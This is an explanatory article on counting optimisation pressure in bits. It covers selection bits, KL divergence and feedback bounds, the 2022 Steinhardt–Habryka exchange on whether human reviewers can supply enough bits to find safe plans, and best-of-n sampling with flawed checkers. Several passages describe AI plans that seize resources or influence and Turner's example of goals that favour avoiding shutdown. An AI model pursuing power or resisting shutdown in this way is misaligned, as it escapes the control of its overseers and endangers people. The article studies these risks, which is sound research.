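# How Many Bits of Optimisation Pressure Can a Training Pipeline Supply?

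## What a bit of optimisation is and how it is counted

AI safety researchers use "optimisation pressure" to mean how strongly a process steers outcomes towards those that rank high by some standard. Training an AI system is such a process, because it finds one of the few models, among an enormous number of possible ones, that can write working code or hold a sensible conversation. The pressure is measured by how rare the result is, usually in bits. An outcome that chance would match or beat one time in two is worth one bit, one time in four is worth two bits, and one time in 1,024 is worth ten. A training process may supply a few dozen useful bits. In 2022 several alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems do what their designers intend) disagreed over whether it can go on to supply thousands or meets an obstacle that money and engineering cannot remove.

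A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them in small steps so that the model's outputs score better. Developers of a language model first train it to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing, which is called pretraining. They then adjust it using people's judgements or the results of automatic tests. Much of this later work is reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) define the agent's policy as the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given the history so far. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of history, action and resulting observation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total. For a chatbot, the action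 is a message, the observation is the user's reply, and the policy is the model itself.

### Selection bits

The count comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), and it needs two ingredients: a ranking of the possible outcomes, and a baseline, meaning the distribution of outcomes before the optimisation in question. Take the outcome that the process reached, find the share f of baseline outcomes that are at least as good, and then

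selection bits = log₂(1/f).

Suppose a factory has eight plans for cutting its electricity bill, and the baseline is a manager who picks one blindly.

| Plan reached | Share at least as good | Selection bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second | 2/8 | 2 |
| Third | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth | 4/8 | 1 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0 |

Taking the logarithm means that the bits for independent achievements can be added. A manager who also finds the best of eight plans for saving water has done something that blind picking achieves once in 64 tries, which is 3 + 3 = 6 bits. The logarithm also keeps large numbers readable. For example, a one-in-a-million solution is worth 19.9 bits.

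Luck alone can produce a small count. The blind manager averages about 1.09 bits over many picks without optimising anything. Larger counts are stronger evidence of optimisation, because the probability that a blind pick reaches k bits or more is at most 2^-k.

### Baselines, values and effort

The number of bits depends on the baseline. Someone striking letter keys at random would type a given correct reply of twenty letters once in 26^20 attempts, so the reply is worth 94 bits against that baseline. If a language model already gives the reply one time in four, further training can supply only 2 bits. Yudkowsky saw the same effect in people's judgements of machines. A solution that looks obvious to a human seems to involve no optimisation, even if a chimpanzee might never find it, because the human has implicitly taken human intelligence as the baseline. He also noted that one can count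 the work of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, once, when its programmers wrote it, or afresh in every game. Similarly, in training one can count the selection of a model or the selection of each answer it gives.

The count also depends on which outcomes are listed. Add eight worthless plans to the factory's eight and the best plan rises from 3 bits to 4, though nobody has done any more work. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that compares several ways of counting, objected that finding the right default distribution is more or less the entire problem. Whoever sets the baseline must already know, for example, that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. The objection has force for agents acting in the open world, but less for a training pipeline, because engineers can sample from the model as it stood before a given stage of training and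 use that as the baseline.

A second difficulty is that a solution's rank does not show how valuable it is. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, pointed out that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but barely better, is nothing to fear. A commenter gave an example in which every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half are worth at least 0.99. One bit of selection then secures 0.99, and the next hundred bits together can add at most 0.01. A near-perfect score on an easy problem can therefore represent only a few bits. Another commenter considered this a strength of the measure, because it correctly reflects how little room the task leaves for improvement.

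The number of bits also doesn't measure effort, as an example from the same discussion shows. One task is to find y so that x + y = z, given x and z. Another is to find an assignment of true and false to the variables of a given logical formula that makes the formula true. The tasks can be arranged so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, which makes their solutions worth the same number of bits. But the first takes a single subtraction, while the second is the problem known as SAT, for which no method is known to be fast in every case. A critic in the thread complained that exhaustive search gets the maximum score. Armstrong replied that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, so a search that runs out of time scores nothing. That is a fair defence of the number as a record of what a system achieved, but the number is still useless for estimating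 how much computation a task requires.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries two repairs that use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The zero and unit of these numbers are arbitrary, as in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, so shifting or rescaling the numbers should not change a sound measure of optimisation.

One repair uses a share of value instead of a share of outcomes. It takes the expected utility that the baseline delivers above the worst possible outcome and measures the fraction that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one being scored. If the eight plans are worth 1 to 8 units, they are worth 0 to 7 when measured from the worst plan, for a total of 28. The best plan accounts for 7 of the 28, which is a quarter, or 2 bits. But adding an outcome that cannot happen changes the count. Suppose there is a ninth plan worth minus a million,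 which the manager never picks. Every other plan is now about a million units above the worst, so the best plan's share falls to about an eighth and the count rises to 3 bits. The post says this effect drives the count towards zero, but the calculation returns it to the ordinary rank-based figure.

The other repair uses a method from the alignment researcher John Wentworth for turning a utility function u into a probability distribution, with each outcome's probability proportional to 2^u. Raising expected utility is then equivalent to lowering the cross-entropy between the actual outcomes and that distribution, where cross-entropy is the average number of bits needed to describe the outcomes in a code built for the distribution. But the difference in bits between two actions exactly equals the difference in their expected utility, so multiplying all the utilities by ten makes the same action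 count as ten times as much optimisation. None of the measures in the post avoids these problems. For training, the rank-based count with an explicit baseline remains the most usable, as long as one asks separately how much the extra bits are worth.

### Two other quantities in bits

Discussions of training often put two further quantities in the same unit. KL divergence, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler, measures how far training has moved a model from its baseline, whether or not it has moved anywhere good. For each output x, divide the probability π(x) that the trained model gives it by the probability π₀(x) that the baseline gives it, take the logarithm, and average over the trained model's outputs:

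KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log₂(π(x)/π₀(x)).

Many papers use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Feedback bits are the information that labels, pieces of text or rewards reveal to the learner. A yes/no verdict carries at most one bit, and a score with eight possible values carries at most three. Predictable feedback carries less. If one answer in 1,024 is right, the verdict on a random guess is nearly always "no", so it reveals about 0.011 bits on average.

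Suppose a question has 1,024 equally likely answers, only one of which is right, and a checker judges the answer given. A checker is any person, program or model that judges whether an answer is good. The wrong answers all tie for last place, so the right answer counts as 10 selection bits (2^10 = 1,024) and a wrong one counts as zero.

| What the learner does | Feedback bits | KL divergence | Selection bits, on average |
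|---|---|---|---|
| Asks ten yes/no questions, each halving the candidates, and gives the right answer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Asks nine such questions and picks one of the two candidates left | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Hears a thousand coin tosses unrelated to the question, then guesses | 1,000 | 0 | 0.01 |

A model can thus move far from its baseline without any gain, and it can take in a lot of information that doesn't improve its choices. Lu and colleagues make the second point about reinforcement learning in general. They argue that bits are only a means to reward for an agent, whereas they are the goal for an engineer designing a communication line.

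KL divergence still limits selection, since average selection can exceed it by at most one bit on any task with only right and wrong answers. For example, the smallest change that makes the model right half the time puts half the probability on the right answer and spreads the rest over the wrong answers in the same proportions as before. This change has a KL divergence of 4.0 bits and yields 5 selection bits on average.

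### How much feedback a given selection requires

A short argument connects feedback to selection. Let a learner receive B yes/no answers from a checker and then succeed with probability q. Run the same learner again, but disconnect the checker and answer each question by tossing a fair coin. At every question the coin has an even chance of giving the answer that the checker would have given, however the learner chose the question and whatever came before. All B tosses therefore agree with the checker with probability 1/2^B. When they do agree, the learner sees exactly what it would have seen in the real run, and it succeeds with probability q. Runs with a wrong toss may succeed too, which can only raise the total. So the success rate with guessed answers, p₀, satisfies

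p₀ ≥ q/2^B, and hence B ≥ log₂(q/p₀).

If a learner succeeds once in a million runs when its feedback is guessed, it needs at least 19 answers to succeed half the time. If it succeeds once in 2^1000 runs with guessed feedback, it needs at least 999. A learner that asks uninformative questions will need far more than these minimums, and the argument doesn't show that any learner can reach them.

The quantity p₀ is the success rate of the whole learning procedure when the answers are guessed, so it includes whatever the procedure can work out without feedback. In the subtraction problem above, a learner that can subtract has a p₀ of 1 and needs no feedback, even if an untrained model would have had to guess among a million values. Computation and prior knowledge raise p₀, so feedback has to supply fewer bits.

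Other fields reached the same inequality. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) studies how analysts can be misled when they use one dataset repeatedly. Suppose that, for any conclusion fixed in advance, a random dataset has at most probability β of being misleading. If an algorithm instead chooses one of N possible outputs after seeing the data, the probability of a misleading result is at most N × β. A string of B yes/no answers has N = 2^B possible values, which gives the same factor as in the coin-tossing argument, where "success" takes the place of "misleading". The paper also shows that when each analysis depends on the one before, the factors multiply, so the bits add.

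The same rule applies to secrets in cryptography. *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Reyzin and Smith, 2007) measures a secret by its min-entropy, the negative logarithm of an attacker's best chance of guessing it, and states that revealing λ bits lowers the min-entropy by at most λ on average. If an attacker with one chance in 2^40 learns ten bits, the chance rises on average to at most one in 2^30, about one in a billion.

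*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) gives a related but looser bound that uses average information. If hitting the target blindly would take S selection bits, the success rate of any search is at most (I + D + 1)/S, where I is the mutual information between target and feedback (how much, on average, the feedback reveals about the target) and D measures how predictable the target was beforehand. With S = 1,000, D = 0 and I = 99, the ceiling on success is 10 per cent, yet 99 yes/no answers could lift success only to one in 2^901. The ceiling is so much higher because I is an average. A source that reveals the whole target one time in ten, and nothing otherwise, supplies 100 bits on average and does give 10 per cent success, but it has to convey 1,000 bits each time it reveals the target. An average number of bits per training task can therefore be badly misleading if a few tasks carry nearly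 all of the information.

### Wentworth's question

This seems to conflict with a well-known result in the alignment literature. Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can unlock, and conjectured that the answer was one. He then accepted a counterexample, in which a channel can carry a million-bit message but outputs only zeros unless it receives a random 50-bit password. A system that has to guess the password succeeds once in 2^50 attempts, so on average it has about a billionth of a bit of influence over the output. A system that has seen the password controls all million bits. Observing 50 bits therefore multiplies the available optimisation by 2^50, whereas under the conjecture it could add only 50 bits.

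The guessed-feedback inequality still holds because it uses a different baseline. It compares the system with the same system guessing the password, which writes the intended million-bit message with probability 1/2^50. Seeing the password makes success certain, so q/p₀ is 2^50 and the observation supplies exactly 50 bits of selection. Wentworth measures optimisation by how much of a randomly assigned goal an onlooker could read off from the outcome. On that measure, the full million bits appear once the door opens, although the channel and the system's ability to compose the message already existed. Similarly, a modest amount of feedback can bring out a large ability in a pretrained model. The change is small relative to the pretrained model, even though it is very large relative to random parameters.

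*Proof Explained* goes through in detail a theorem by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd that seems at first to support the rejected conjecture. The theorem concerns a controller that tries to reduce the entropy, or disorder, of its environment. The reduction can exceed the best that any blind controller achieves by at most the mutual information between the controller's actions and the environment's starting state, so each bit of mutual information allows at most one extra bit of reduction.

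In the post's main example, the environment holds a random 5-bit string and resets to 00000 if the controller guesses it. A controller that sees four of the bits lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, a reduction of 2.17. A controller that sees none of them can lower it by at most 1 bit, so the first controller must have used at least 1.17 bits of information. It actually used 4, so the bound can be quite loose.

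The theorem is consistent with the password example, again because of the baseline. Touchette and Lloyd let the blind controller have whichever starting distribution suits it best, including one in which the password is fixed and the controller happens to use it. The baseline then already includes the million bits, so the observation adds little. *Proof Explained* shows that the theorem needs this baseline, because the inequality is false if the blind controller must start from the same distribution as the sighted one.

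### Three kinds of limit

A training pipeline needs useful bits, meaning selection towards what its designers want, which may differ from what a checker accepts. Three different things can limit the supply of useful bits.

A fundamental obstacle is a ceiling on useful bits that stays in place however much anyone spends. Suppose a checker accepts one answer in 1,024, and half of those it accepts are wrong in a way it cannot detect. Drawing more samples will produce more accepted answers, but half of them will still be wrong, even after a trillion samples. A better checker would raise this ceiling, so anyone who calls an obstacle fundamental needs to argue that no checker people could build would remove it.

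When the resources required grow exponentially with the number of bits, there is no ceiling on the bits, but each further bit doubles the resources needed. In blind sampling, for example, 20 bits take about a million tries, 40 bits about a trillion, and 100 bits about 10^30, so a thousand times as many tries adds only about ten bits. In practice, progress stops at a point that depends on the resources available.

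Under a cost limit, by contrast, the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits. The learner who halves the candidates with each question needs 10 questions for 10 bits and 1,000 for 1,000. More money or better engineering yields more selection at a steady rate, so whether thousands of bits are affordable depends on the cost per bit and the budget.

Under the guessed-feedback inequality, each additional bit of selection beyond what the learner could achieve with guessed answers requires at least one more bit of feedback. The inequality doesn't cap selection, and nothing in its derivation makes this minimum rise with each bit. A cap, or a doubling of the resources needed for each further bit, has to come from errors in the checker, from the computation needed to find good candidates, or from a way of gathering feedback in which almost every verdict is a "no" that the learner could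 have predicted.

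## The 2022 exchange: from 7 bits to 33, and then to thousands

When good plans are rare and a reviewer can only accept or reject them, almost every verdict is a predictable "no". The 2022 disagreement, in the comments under a blog post, was about whether training can escape this situation. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon (2022) paraphrases a conversation with Wentworth about an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Someone asks the oracle for plans to cure cancer, intending to read each one and throw out any that are harmful.

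In Raemon's paraphrase, Wentworth replies that the space of plans is "exponentially huge" and most plans in it fail, though people picture a hundred plans of which perhaps half are reasonable. Most plans that would work begin by acquiring money, influence or other resources, because these help with almost any goal, and most ways of acquiring them are bad for people. Human values take far more bits to describe than the general strategy of pursuing a goal, so only a tiny share of the plans that work also respect human values. A careful reader could go through an enormous number of plans before finding one worth carrying out.

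Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher whose debate with Yudkowsky had prompted the post, objected that the same argument applies to any task. Its steps stay the same if the cancer cure is replaced with beating a grandmaster at chess, yet chess programs beat grandmasters without acquiring anything. He guessed that the argument also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The rarity of successful plans alone therefore doesn't put a task out of reach. It also matters how the search for those plans works, which the exchange about bits went on to discuss.

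### Seven bits against 33

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher whose side of the exchange appears in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, asked why it should matter whether 1 per cent of plans are good or only 0.00000001 per cent. He argued that anyone who can tell good plans from bad can combine that ability with an optimiser to find good plans, even if they are rare. Finding one plan in 100 takes 6.6 bits of selection and finding one in 10 billion takes 33.2, so he compared 7 bits with 33 and saw no clear difference in kind. He also said he would be surprised if a process could reach 50 bits and then meet a fundamental obstacle.

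Whether 33 bits is close to 7 depends on how much work each extra bit adds to the search. If each bit takes about the same amount of work, the harder search takes roughly five times as much as the easier one. If the search samples blindly, the harder one takes 100 million times as much. Steinhardt's comparison thus assumes that work grows in proportion to the number of bits, and most of the objections to it are to that assumption.

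### Ten hours for every plan

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, asked how this would work if judging a plan takes ten hours of thinking about its consequences. Steinhardt answered that one would train a neural network to imitate the judgements and then use reinforcement learning to find plans the network rates highly. He thought the versions of the technique available at the time could easily supply 33 bits.

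Habryka replied that nobody could gather the judgements. He calculated that a reviewer would have to read 10^8 plans to see even one approved, which would take about 100,000 years at ten hours per plan. The correct figure is 10^10 plans, because 0.00000001 per cent is one in 10^10; overlooking the per cent sign gives 10^8. Reading 10^10 plans would take 10^11 hours, or about 11 million years without a break. Reaching 50 bits this way would take more than a trillion years.

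Steinhardt agreed that the task would be hopeless if "good" and "bad" were the only signals. In practice, he said, reviewers would rank the plans and training would move towards the better ones. His example came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper that had introduced the technique on a large scale. In it, Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no ready-made reward function. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to maximise the predicted reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat.

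The first clips came from an untrained robot, so a reviewer who approved only successful backflips would have rejected them all. But one failed attempt can look more like a backflip than another, and a reviewer can record that difference by comparing clips. Feedback that ranks failed attempts by how close they came is called partial credit.

The experiment shows that ranking can guide a search towards behaviour that the untrained system doesn't produce, but not that people could supply Steinhardt's 33 bits for long plans with little reviewing time. Christiano and colleagues did not estimate what fraction of untrained robots would do a backflip by chance, so we can't calculate a number of selection bits from their result. Their paid reviewers needed only three to five seconds for a typical comparison. If each of the 900 comparisons had involved two plans that took ten hours each to review,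 the reviewing would have taken 18,000 hours, or nine years of full-time work. Habryka accepted that ranking helps, but thought it changed the problem considerably and still doubted that anyone would get 33 bits in a reasonable time at ten hours per judgement.

### One-shot and staged selection

A simple model shows how much ranking could save. Suppose that a plan consists of 33 either-or decisions and is good only if all 33 are right. There are 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, possible plans, so picking out the good one takes 33 bits, close to Steinhardt's figure. A reviewer who can only accept or reject whole plans may have to read all 8.6 billion.

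The reviewer can also work in stages. The AI writes out a plan for each of the eight ways to make the first three decisions, leaving the other thirty at some default, and the reviewer keeps the best plan. The AI then fixes those three decisions and repeats the process with the next three. Settling all 33 decisions takes eleven rounds, or 88 reviews. At ten hours each, the reviews take 880 hours, or 22 forty-hour weeks.

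The size of the groups matters, as long as the reviewer can always pick the best version:

| Plans compared per round | Rounds | Reviews | Hours of reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 66 | 660 |
| 8 | 11 | 88 | 880 |
| 2,048 | 3 | 6,144 | 61,440 |
| 8.6 billion | 1 | 8.6 billion | 86 billion |

All four rows reach 33 bits. In the last row, the reviewer makes one enormous selection, so the work grows exponentially, doubling with each either-or decision added to the plan. In the second row, three more decisions require only eight more reviews.

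Staged selection is also consistent with the minimum from the guessed-feedback argument. Choosing one plan out of eight conveys 3 bits, so eleven choices convey 33 bits, the least feedback that could raise a success rate of one in 2^33 to certainty.

Steinhardt mentioned two other ways to get more out of a review, and the same model gives a rough idea of their value. First, the reviewer could label the bad part of a plan. If the reviewer points out one wrong decision each time, the AI can reverse it and resubmit. A random plan starts with 16.5 wrong decisions on average, so the AI needs about 17 or 18 reviews, including the final approval. Second, a very capable AI could use its general knowledge of people, instead of examples, to predict what the reviewers would approve. If it could settle 23 of the 33 decisions correctly this way, 1,024 plans would remain, and even a reviewer who could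 only accept or reject would get through them in about five working years. Habryka said that more detailed feedback of this sort would make him more optimistic, but he was pessimistic that anyone would work out how to give it.

### What the stages assume

Searching in rounds reduces the number of plans only if the reviewer can give partial credit. In the first round, thirty decisions are unsettled, so all eight plans will almost certainly fail, but the reviewer must still see which one has the first three decisions right. If every flawed plan looks equally bad, the reviewer learns nothing and the search goes back to 8.6 billion plans.

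It also matters whether a decision that looks right early on remains right later. One commenter, Nate Soares, pointed out that a plan for scientific research can't be written out in full, because each experiment depends on the results of earlier ones and the tree of possibilities soon becomes too large. A workable plan would therefore need steps something like "run the experiment, think about the result and decide what to do next", and an AI to do the thinking. A reviewer can compare two proposals for the first experiment, but ten hours of reading may reveal little about how the AI will respond to results that nobody has seen yet.

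Reviewers' mistakes also accumulate. Someone who picks the right version nine times in ten has only a 31 per cent chance of getting through all eleven rounds without a mistake. Asking several people to review each plan would help if their mistakes were independent, but it would require more reviews per round.

The last requirement is that the oracle's proposals change after each round. If it keeps drawing plans from its original distribution regardless of the reviewer's choices, choosing the best of 88 plans supplies only about 6.5 bits, even though the reviewer does as much work as in the staged search. The other 26.5 bits come from starting each round where the last one ended. A commenter on Raemon's post drew a similar contrast between evolution, which builds things piece by piece and tests the pieces in reality, and an oracle that wanders through the space of plans without such checks.

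Christiano and colleagues tested something close to this last requirement in a variant of their experiments where they collected all of the comparisons at the start of training. The network that predicted people's choices then captured only part of what they wanted, because it had not been trained on the behaviour that the agent developed later. In the game Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same long rallies. So reviewers have to keep judging new behaviour, and each new set of judgements takes a lot of work when the plan is long.

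The learned network must also be able to represent what the reviewers are responding to. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), the same kind of simulated robot learned to do a double backflip from 300 human judgements, a third as many as the single backflip had taken, which supports Steinhardt's remark that the techniques keep improving. But the robot failed to learn the double backflip when the network scored each moment separately, because that network could not track how many times the robot had turned. Human judgements can therefore contain the necessary information and still fail to guide training.

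### Success that training can't repeat

Habryka's second objection would apply even if reviewing plans took no effort. He said Steinhardt's argument treats the AI's occasional good plans as the result of random noise, and assumes training can make them more frequent. But the AI may have a structural reason for proposing bad plans. If almost everything it has learned about solving problems leads it to acquire resources, it might still occasionally propose a harmless plan by chance, but training on those plans would not teach it to produce more of them reliably. He suspected that there might be no way to get a harmless plan without sampling at least 10,000 plans each time.

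He gave an analogy, which he himself called a bad one, of a Go program that loses 99.999 per cent of its games against an expert AI. He said one can't turn it into a program that wins half of them, even though the gap is "only 33 bits". That figure is wrong, since one win in 100,000 is 16.6 bits and the improvement to one in two is 15.6. But his concern doesn't depend on the figure. If the weak program wins only when its opponent blunders, its winning games may contain no skill for training to copy.

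Go is nevertheless a difficult example for his side. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero progressed from random moves to superhuman play by playing against itself. Two equally strong players each win about half of their games, so each result carries close to one bit. A program that beats the expert once in 100,000 games gets only about 0.0002 bits per game, so self-play was a much better source of feedback. But Go supplies endless opponents at the right level and a definite result for every game, and nobody has shown that there is an equivalent for plans to cure cancer.

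Steinhardt asked in what sense the AI's bias would be costly to replace. If the worry was that approved plans would do worse on the AI's original objective, designers could trade one against the other. Let F(x) be the cost of policy x on the original objective and A(x) the reviewers' disapproval of it. Training then minimises

F(x) + c × A(x),

and the designers raise c until the AI gives approval enough weight. Suppose there are three policies:

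| Policy | F | A | Total at c = 0.1 | Total at c = 1 | Total at c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthless | 1 | 9 | 1.9 | 10 | 46 |
| Moderate | 3 | 4 | 3.4 | 7 | 23 |
| Cautious | 8 | 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 13 |

The lowest total moves from the ruthless policy to the moderate one and then to the cautious one. As Steinhardt noted, varying c this way traces out approximately the best available compromises. But some compromises never have the lowest total. If the moderate policy's disapproval were 7 instead of 4, no value of c would select it, even though neither of the other policies would beat it on both measures.

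This shows how to express the compromise the designers want, but not that training can find it. Habryka answered that he had meant the cost of computation. If an AI is right once in 100 million attempts and there is an efficient way to recognise the right answer, one can run it a billion times. But even at a dollar per run the answer would be very expensive, and he expected that in most such cases nobody would ever get the price of a run anywhere near a dollar. At Steinhardt's rate of one in 10 billion, a billion runs would succeed less than 10 per cent of the time, and a good plan would cost $10 billion on average.

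Habryka also compared the claim to assuming a solution to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Steinhardt replied that Habryka's earlier objections were about a lack of statistical signal, whereas P versus NP is about computation, and that worst-case results had been a poor guide to machine learning. Training a neural network is intractable in the worst case, yet it generally works. He also narrowed his claim to say that, for most problems of the sort that come up in machine learning, people who can recognise good answers can find them with enough engineering. Habryka wasn't sure that this class included finding plans without dangerous side effects, and he thought most real problems are much easier to check than to solve.

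### Thousands of bits

During the exchange, Steinhardt agreed that 33 bits was far too optimistic an estimate of what was needed. He thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the number was between 1,000 and 100,000. He still thought it unlikely that a process could generate 100 bits and then meet a fundamental obstacle, rather than one of engineering or cost.

At 1,000 bits, only one plan in about 10^301 is good, so blind sampling is infeasible on any budget. If the staged search kept working as it does in the model, 1,000 bits would take 334 rounds of eight plans, or 2,672 reviews. At ten hours each, that is about 13 years of full-time work for one person, or one year for a team of 13. Reaching 100,000 bits would take about 1,300 working years, a large but conceivable project for a company. Elapsed time could become the tighter limit. If each round has to build on the one before, 33,334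 rounds of ten hours would last 38 years, even with the eight reviews in each round done in parallel and work continuing around the clock. Comparing 2,048 plans at a time would shorten this to about ten years but require 70 times as many reviews.

A learned network could judge most of the candidates in place of a person. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. How much human work this saves depends on whether the network's judgements remain accurate as the plans change.

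Steinhardt gave neither a derivation nor a baseline for his interval. If the baseline is random typing, 1,000 bits is only 213 correct letters and 100,000 bits is about 21,000, so almost any written plan of a few pages falls within his range. For later training, the baseline is a language model that already writes coherent plans, and nobody in the thread estimated how rare good plans are among those it would write.

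Other numbers in the discussion have the same problem. Steinhardt at one point described the post's view as 10^50 bad plans for each good one, which is 166 bits. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought this might be too small and gave an example of an agent whose first move either shuts it down, leaving a single possible future, or keeps 10^196 futures open. If you take any goal and randomly shuffle which futures it favours, shutting down is the better choice for at most about one shuffled goal in 10^196, which is 651 bits. But this baseline consists of randomly shuffled goals, and training doesn't pick an AI's goals that way. Turner noted that the numbers grow much more slowly for other classes of goals.

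According to another comment, the number of bits needed to avoid a harmful plan may vary greatly with the form the plan takes, even when the goal is the same. If the AI may propose only a chemical mixture to inject into a patient, a plan to seize power would have to be something as elaborate as a mixture containing microscopic robots. Such mixtures are probably much rarer than real treatments, and the more common failure would be a drug that kills the patient as well as the cancer. If the AI instead proposes a computer program to run on a server, the program has to gain some influence over the world before it can treat anyone, and gaining more is then only a small further step.

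### What evidence could settle the disagreement

Steinhardt expects that judgements of failed plans will usually show how to improve them, and that training will turn those improvements into a lasting ability. Habryka expects that for long plans such judgements will require too many resources or provide too little information, and that many successes will still depend on luck. A separate argument in the thread is that reviewers who approve harmful plans by mistake would limit the number of useful bits even if the search worked perfectly.

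An experiment could begin with a task on which a model succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, often enough for researchers to measure. Reviewers would rank failed attempts, the researchers would train the model on the rankings, and other reviewers would then judge single attempts by the new model. Each doubling of the pass rate, the share of attempts that these reviewers accept, is one more bit. If every doubling takes about the same number of reviews, the total number of reviews grows in proportion to the bits, as Steinhardt expects. If each doubling takes twice as many reviews as the last, the total grows exponentially. If the pass rate stops rising however many reviews the researchers add, that would be evidence of an obstacle, though they would still have to find out whether a better network or more informative feedback removes it.

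Testing single attempts distinguishes a lasting improvement in the model from a lucky find. A search that samples thousands of plans and keeps the best can return a good plan without changing the model, so finding another will take as much computation as the first. If training has worked as Steinhardt expects, the computation needed for another good plan falls towards that of running the model once, an outcome Habryka thought unlikely.

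Researchers could test the supply of partial credit before training anything. They could give two experts the same eight failed plans and ask each, separately, to choose the most promising. Experts who chose at random would agree one time in eight. If they agreed much more often than that, it would show that experts can recognise differences between failed plans. Following up the chosen plans would show whether those differences lead towards plans that work.

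## Repeated sampling with an imperfect checker

Steinhardt and Habryka agreed that nobody could find very rare plans by drawing them blindly and reading each one. But when good answers are less rare and a program or another model does the checking, drawing many answers and keeping the best is a common way to improve a language model's output. The method is simple enough that short formulas show how much sampling each bit requires and how much a flawed checker reduces the benefit.

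### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to the same request independently, a checker scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, compare the returned answers with the model's ordinary ones, assuming that no two answers get the same score. A returned answer beats a fresh one n times in n + 1, because each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best. The KL divergence from the original model is

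KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

To see where this comes from, let Q be the share of the model's answers that score below a particular answer. That answer wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability Q^(n−1), and it could be any of the n draws. Choosing the highest-scoring draw therefore multiplies the answer's probability by n × Q^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers, and the average of ln Q over those answers is −1/n.

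With n = 10,000, the formula gives 9.21 − 1.00 = 8.21 nats, or 11.8 bits. The winner typically ranks about one in 10,000, which is 13.3 selection bits. The one-bit limit on the gap between selection and KL divergence holds only for tasks where every answer is either right or wrong, so it doesn't apply here.

For real language models the formula is an upper bound, because a model can write the same answer twice. If a model has only two possible answers and gives each half the time, the best of 10,000 draws is almost always the better one, but the KL divergence is only 1 bit. Gui and colleagues argue that longer answers vary so much that the true KL divergence is close to the bound.

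They also prove that best-of-n is nearly optimal for a given KL divergence, because no other way of reweighting the model's answers can exceed its win rate against the original model by more than one percentage point. Best-of-n requires many draws, so they reduced the number by training a model to imitate its own best-of-n answers. Repeating the process from the new model would be a form of staged selection.

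### The price of each bit

To have a reasonable chance (63 per cent) of drawing an answer that occurs once in 2^k attempts, one needs about 2^k draws. Suppose that writing and checking an answer costs a tenth of a cent:

| Selection bits | Answers drawn | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8,192 | $8 |
| 33 | 8.6 billion | $8.6 million |
| 43 | 8.8 trillion | $8.8 billion |
| 53 | 9 × 10^15 | $9 trillion |
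| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | $1.3 × 10^27 |

A large company could pay for 33 bits, and perhaps for 43, but 63 bits would cost far more than the world produces in a year.

The number of draws a task needs depends on how rare its good answers are, which an average success rate can hide. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined 10,000 answers from a small 2024 model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to each of 128 competition maths problems. The model was right 27 per cent of the time on average. Ten attempts per problem solved 61 per cent of the problems, rather than the 96 per cent expected if all were equally hard, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. With thousands of attempts, it solved 98 per cent at least once. Nearly all of these problems therefore needed no more than about 13 bits, which sampling can supply with little compute.

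The doubling comes from judging whole candidates, as with the plan made of 33 either-or decisions. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) proves a limit on success when one of K equally likely candidates is right. Someone who can ask only whether a particular candidate is right, and who asks q times before naming one, succeeds with probability at most (q + 1)/K. For the 33-decision plan, a billion such questions give at most a 12 per cent chance of success.

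### How far a checker can shift the odds

So far the checker has made no mistakes. A real one has a true acceptance rate, the share of good candidates that it accepts, and a false acceptance rate, the share of bad candidates that it accepts. When it accepts a candidate, the odds that the candidate is good change as follows:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (true acceptance rate / false acceptance rate).

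An acceptance supplies log₂(true acceptance rate / false acceptance rate) bits. A checker that accepts every good candidate and one bad candidate in 128 supplies 7 bits per acceptance.

Suppose one candidate in 1,024 is good. Out of 1,024 candidates, this checker accepts the good one and about 8 of the 1,023 bad ones, so an accepted candidate is good about one time in nine. Drawing more candidates produces more acceptances in the same proportion. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that draws N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random:

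chance of submitting a good candidate = g × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where s is the share of all candidates that the checker accepts and g is the share of accepted candidates that are good. More draws raise the second factor towards 1 but leave g unchanged.

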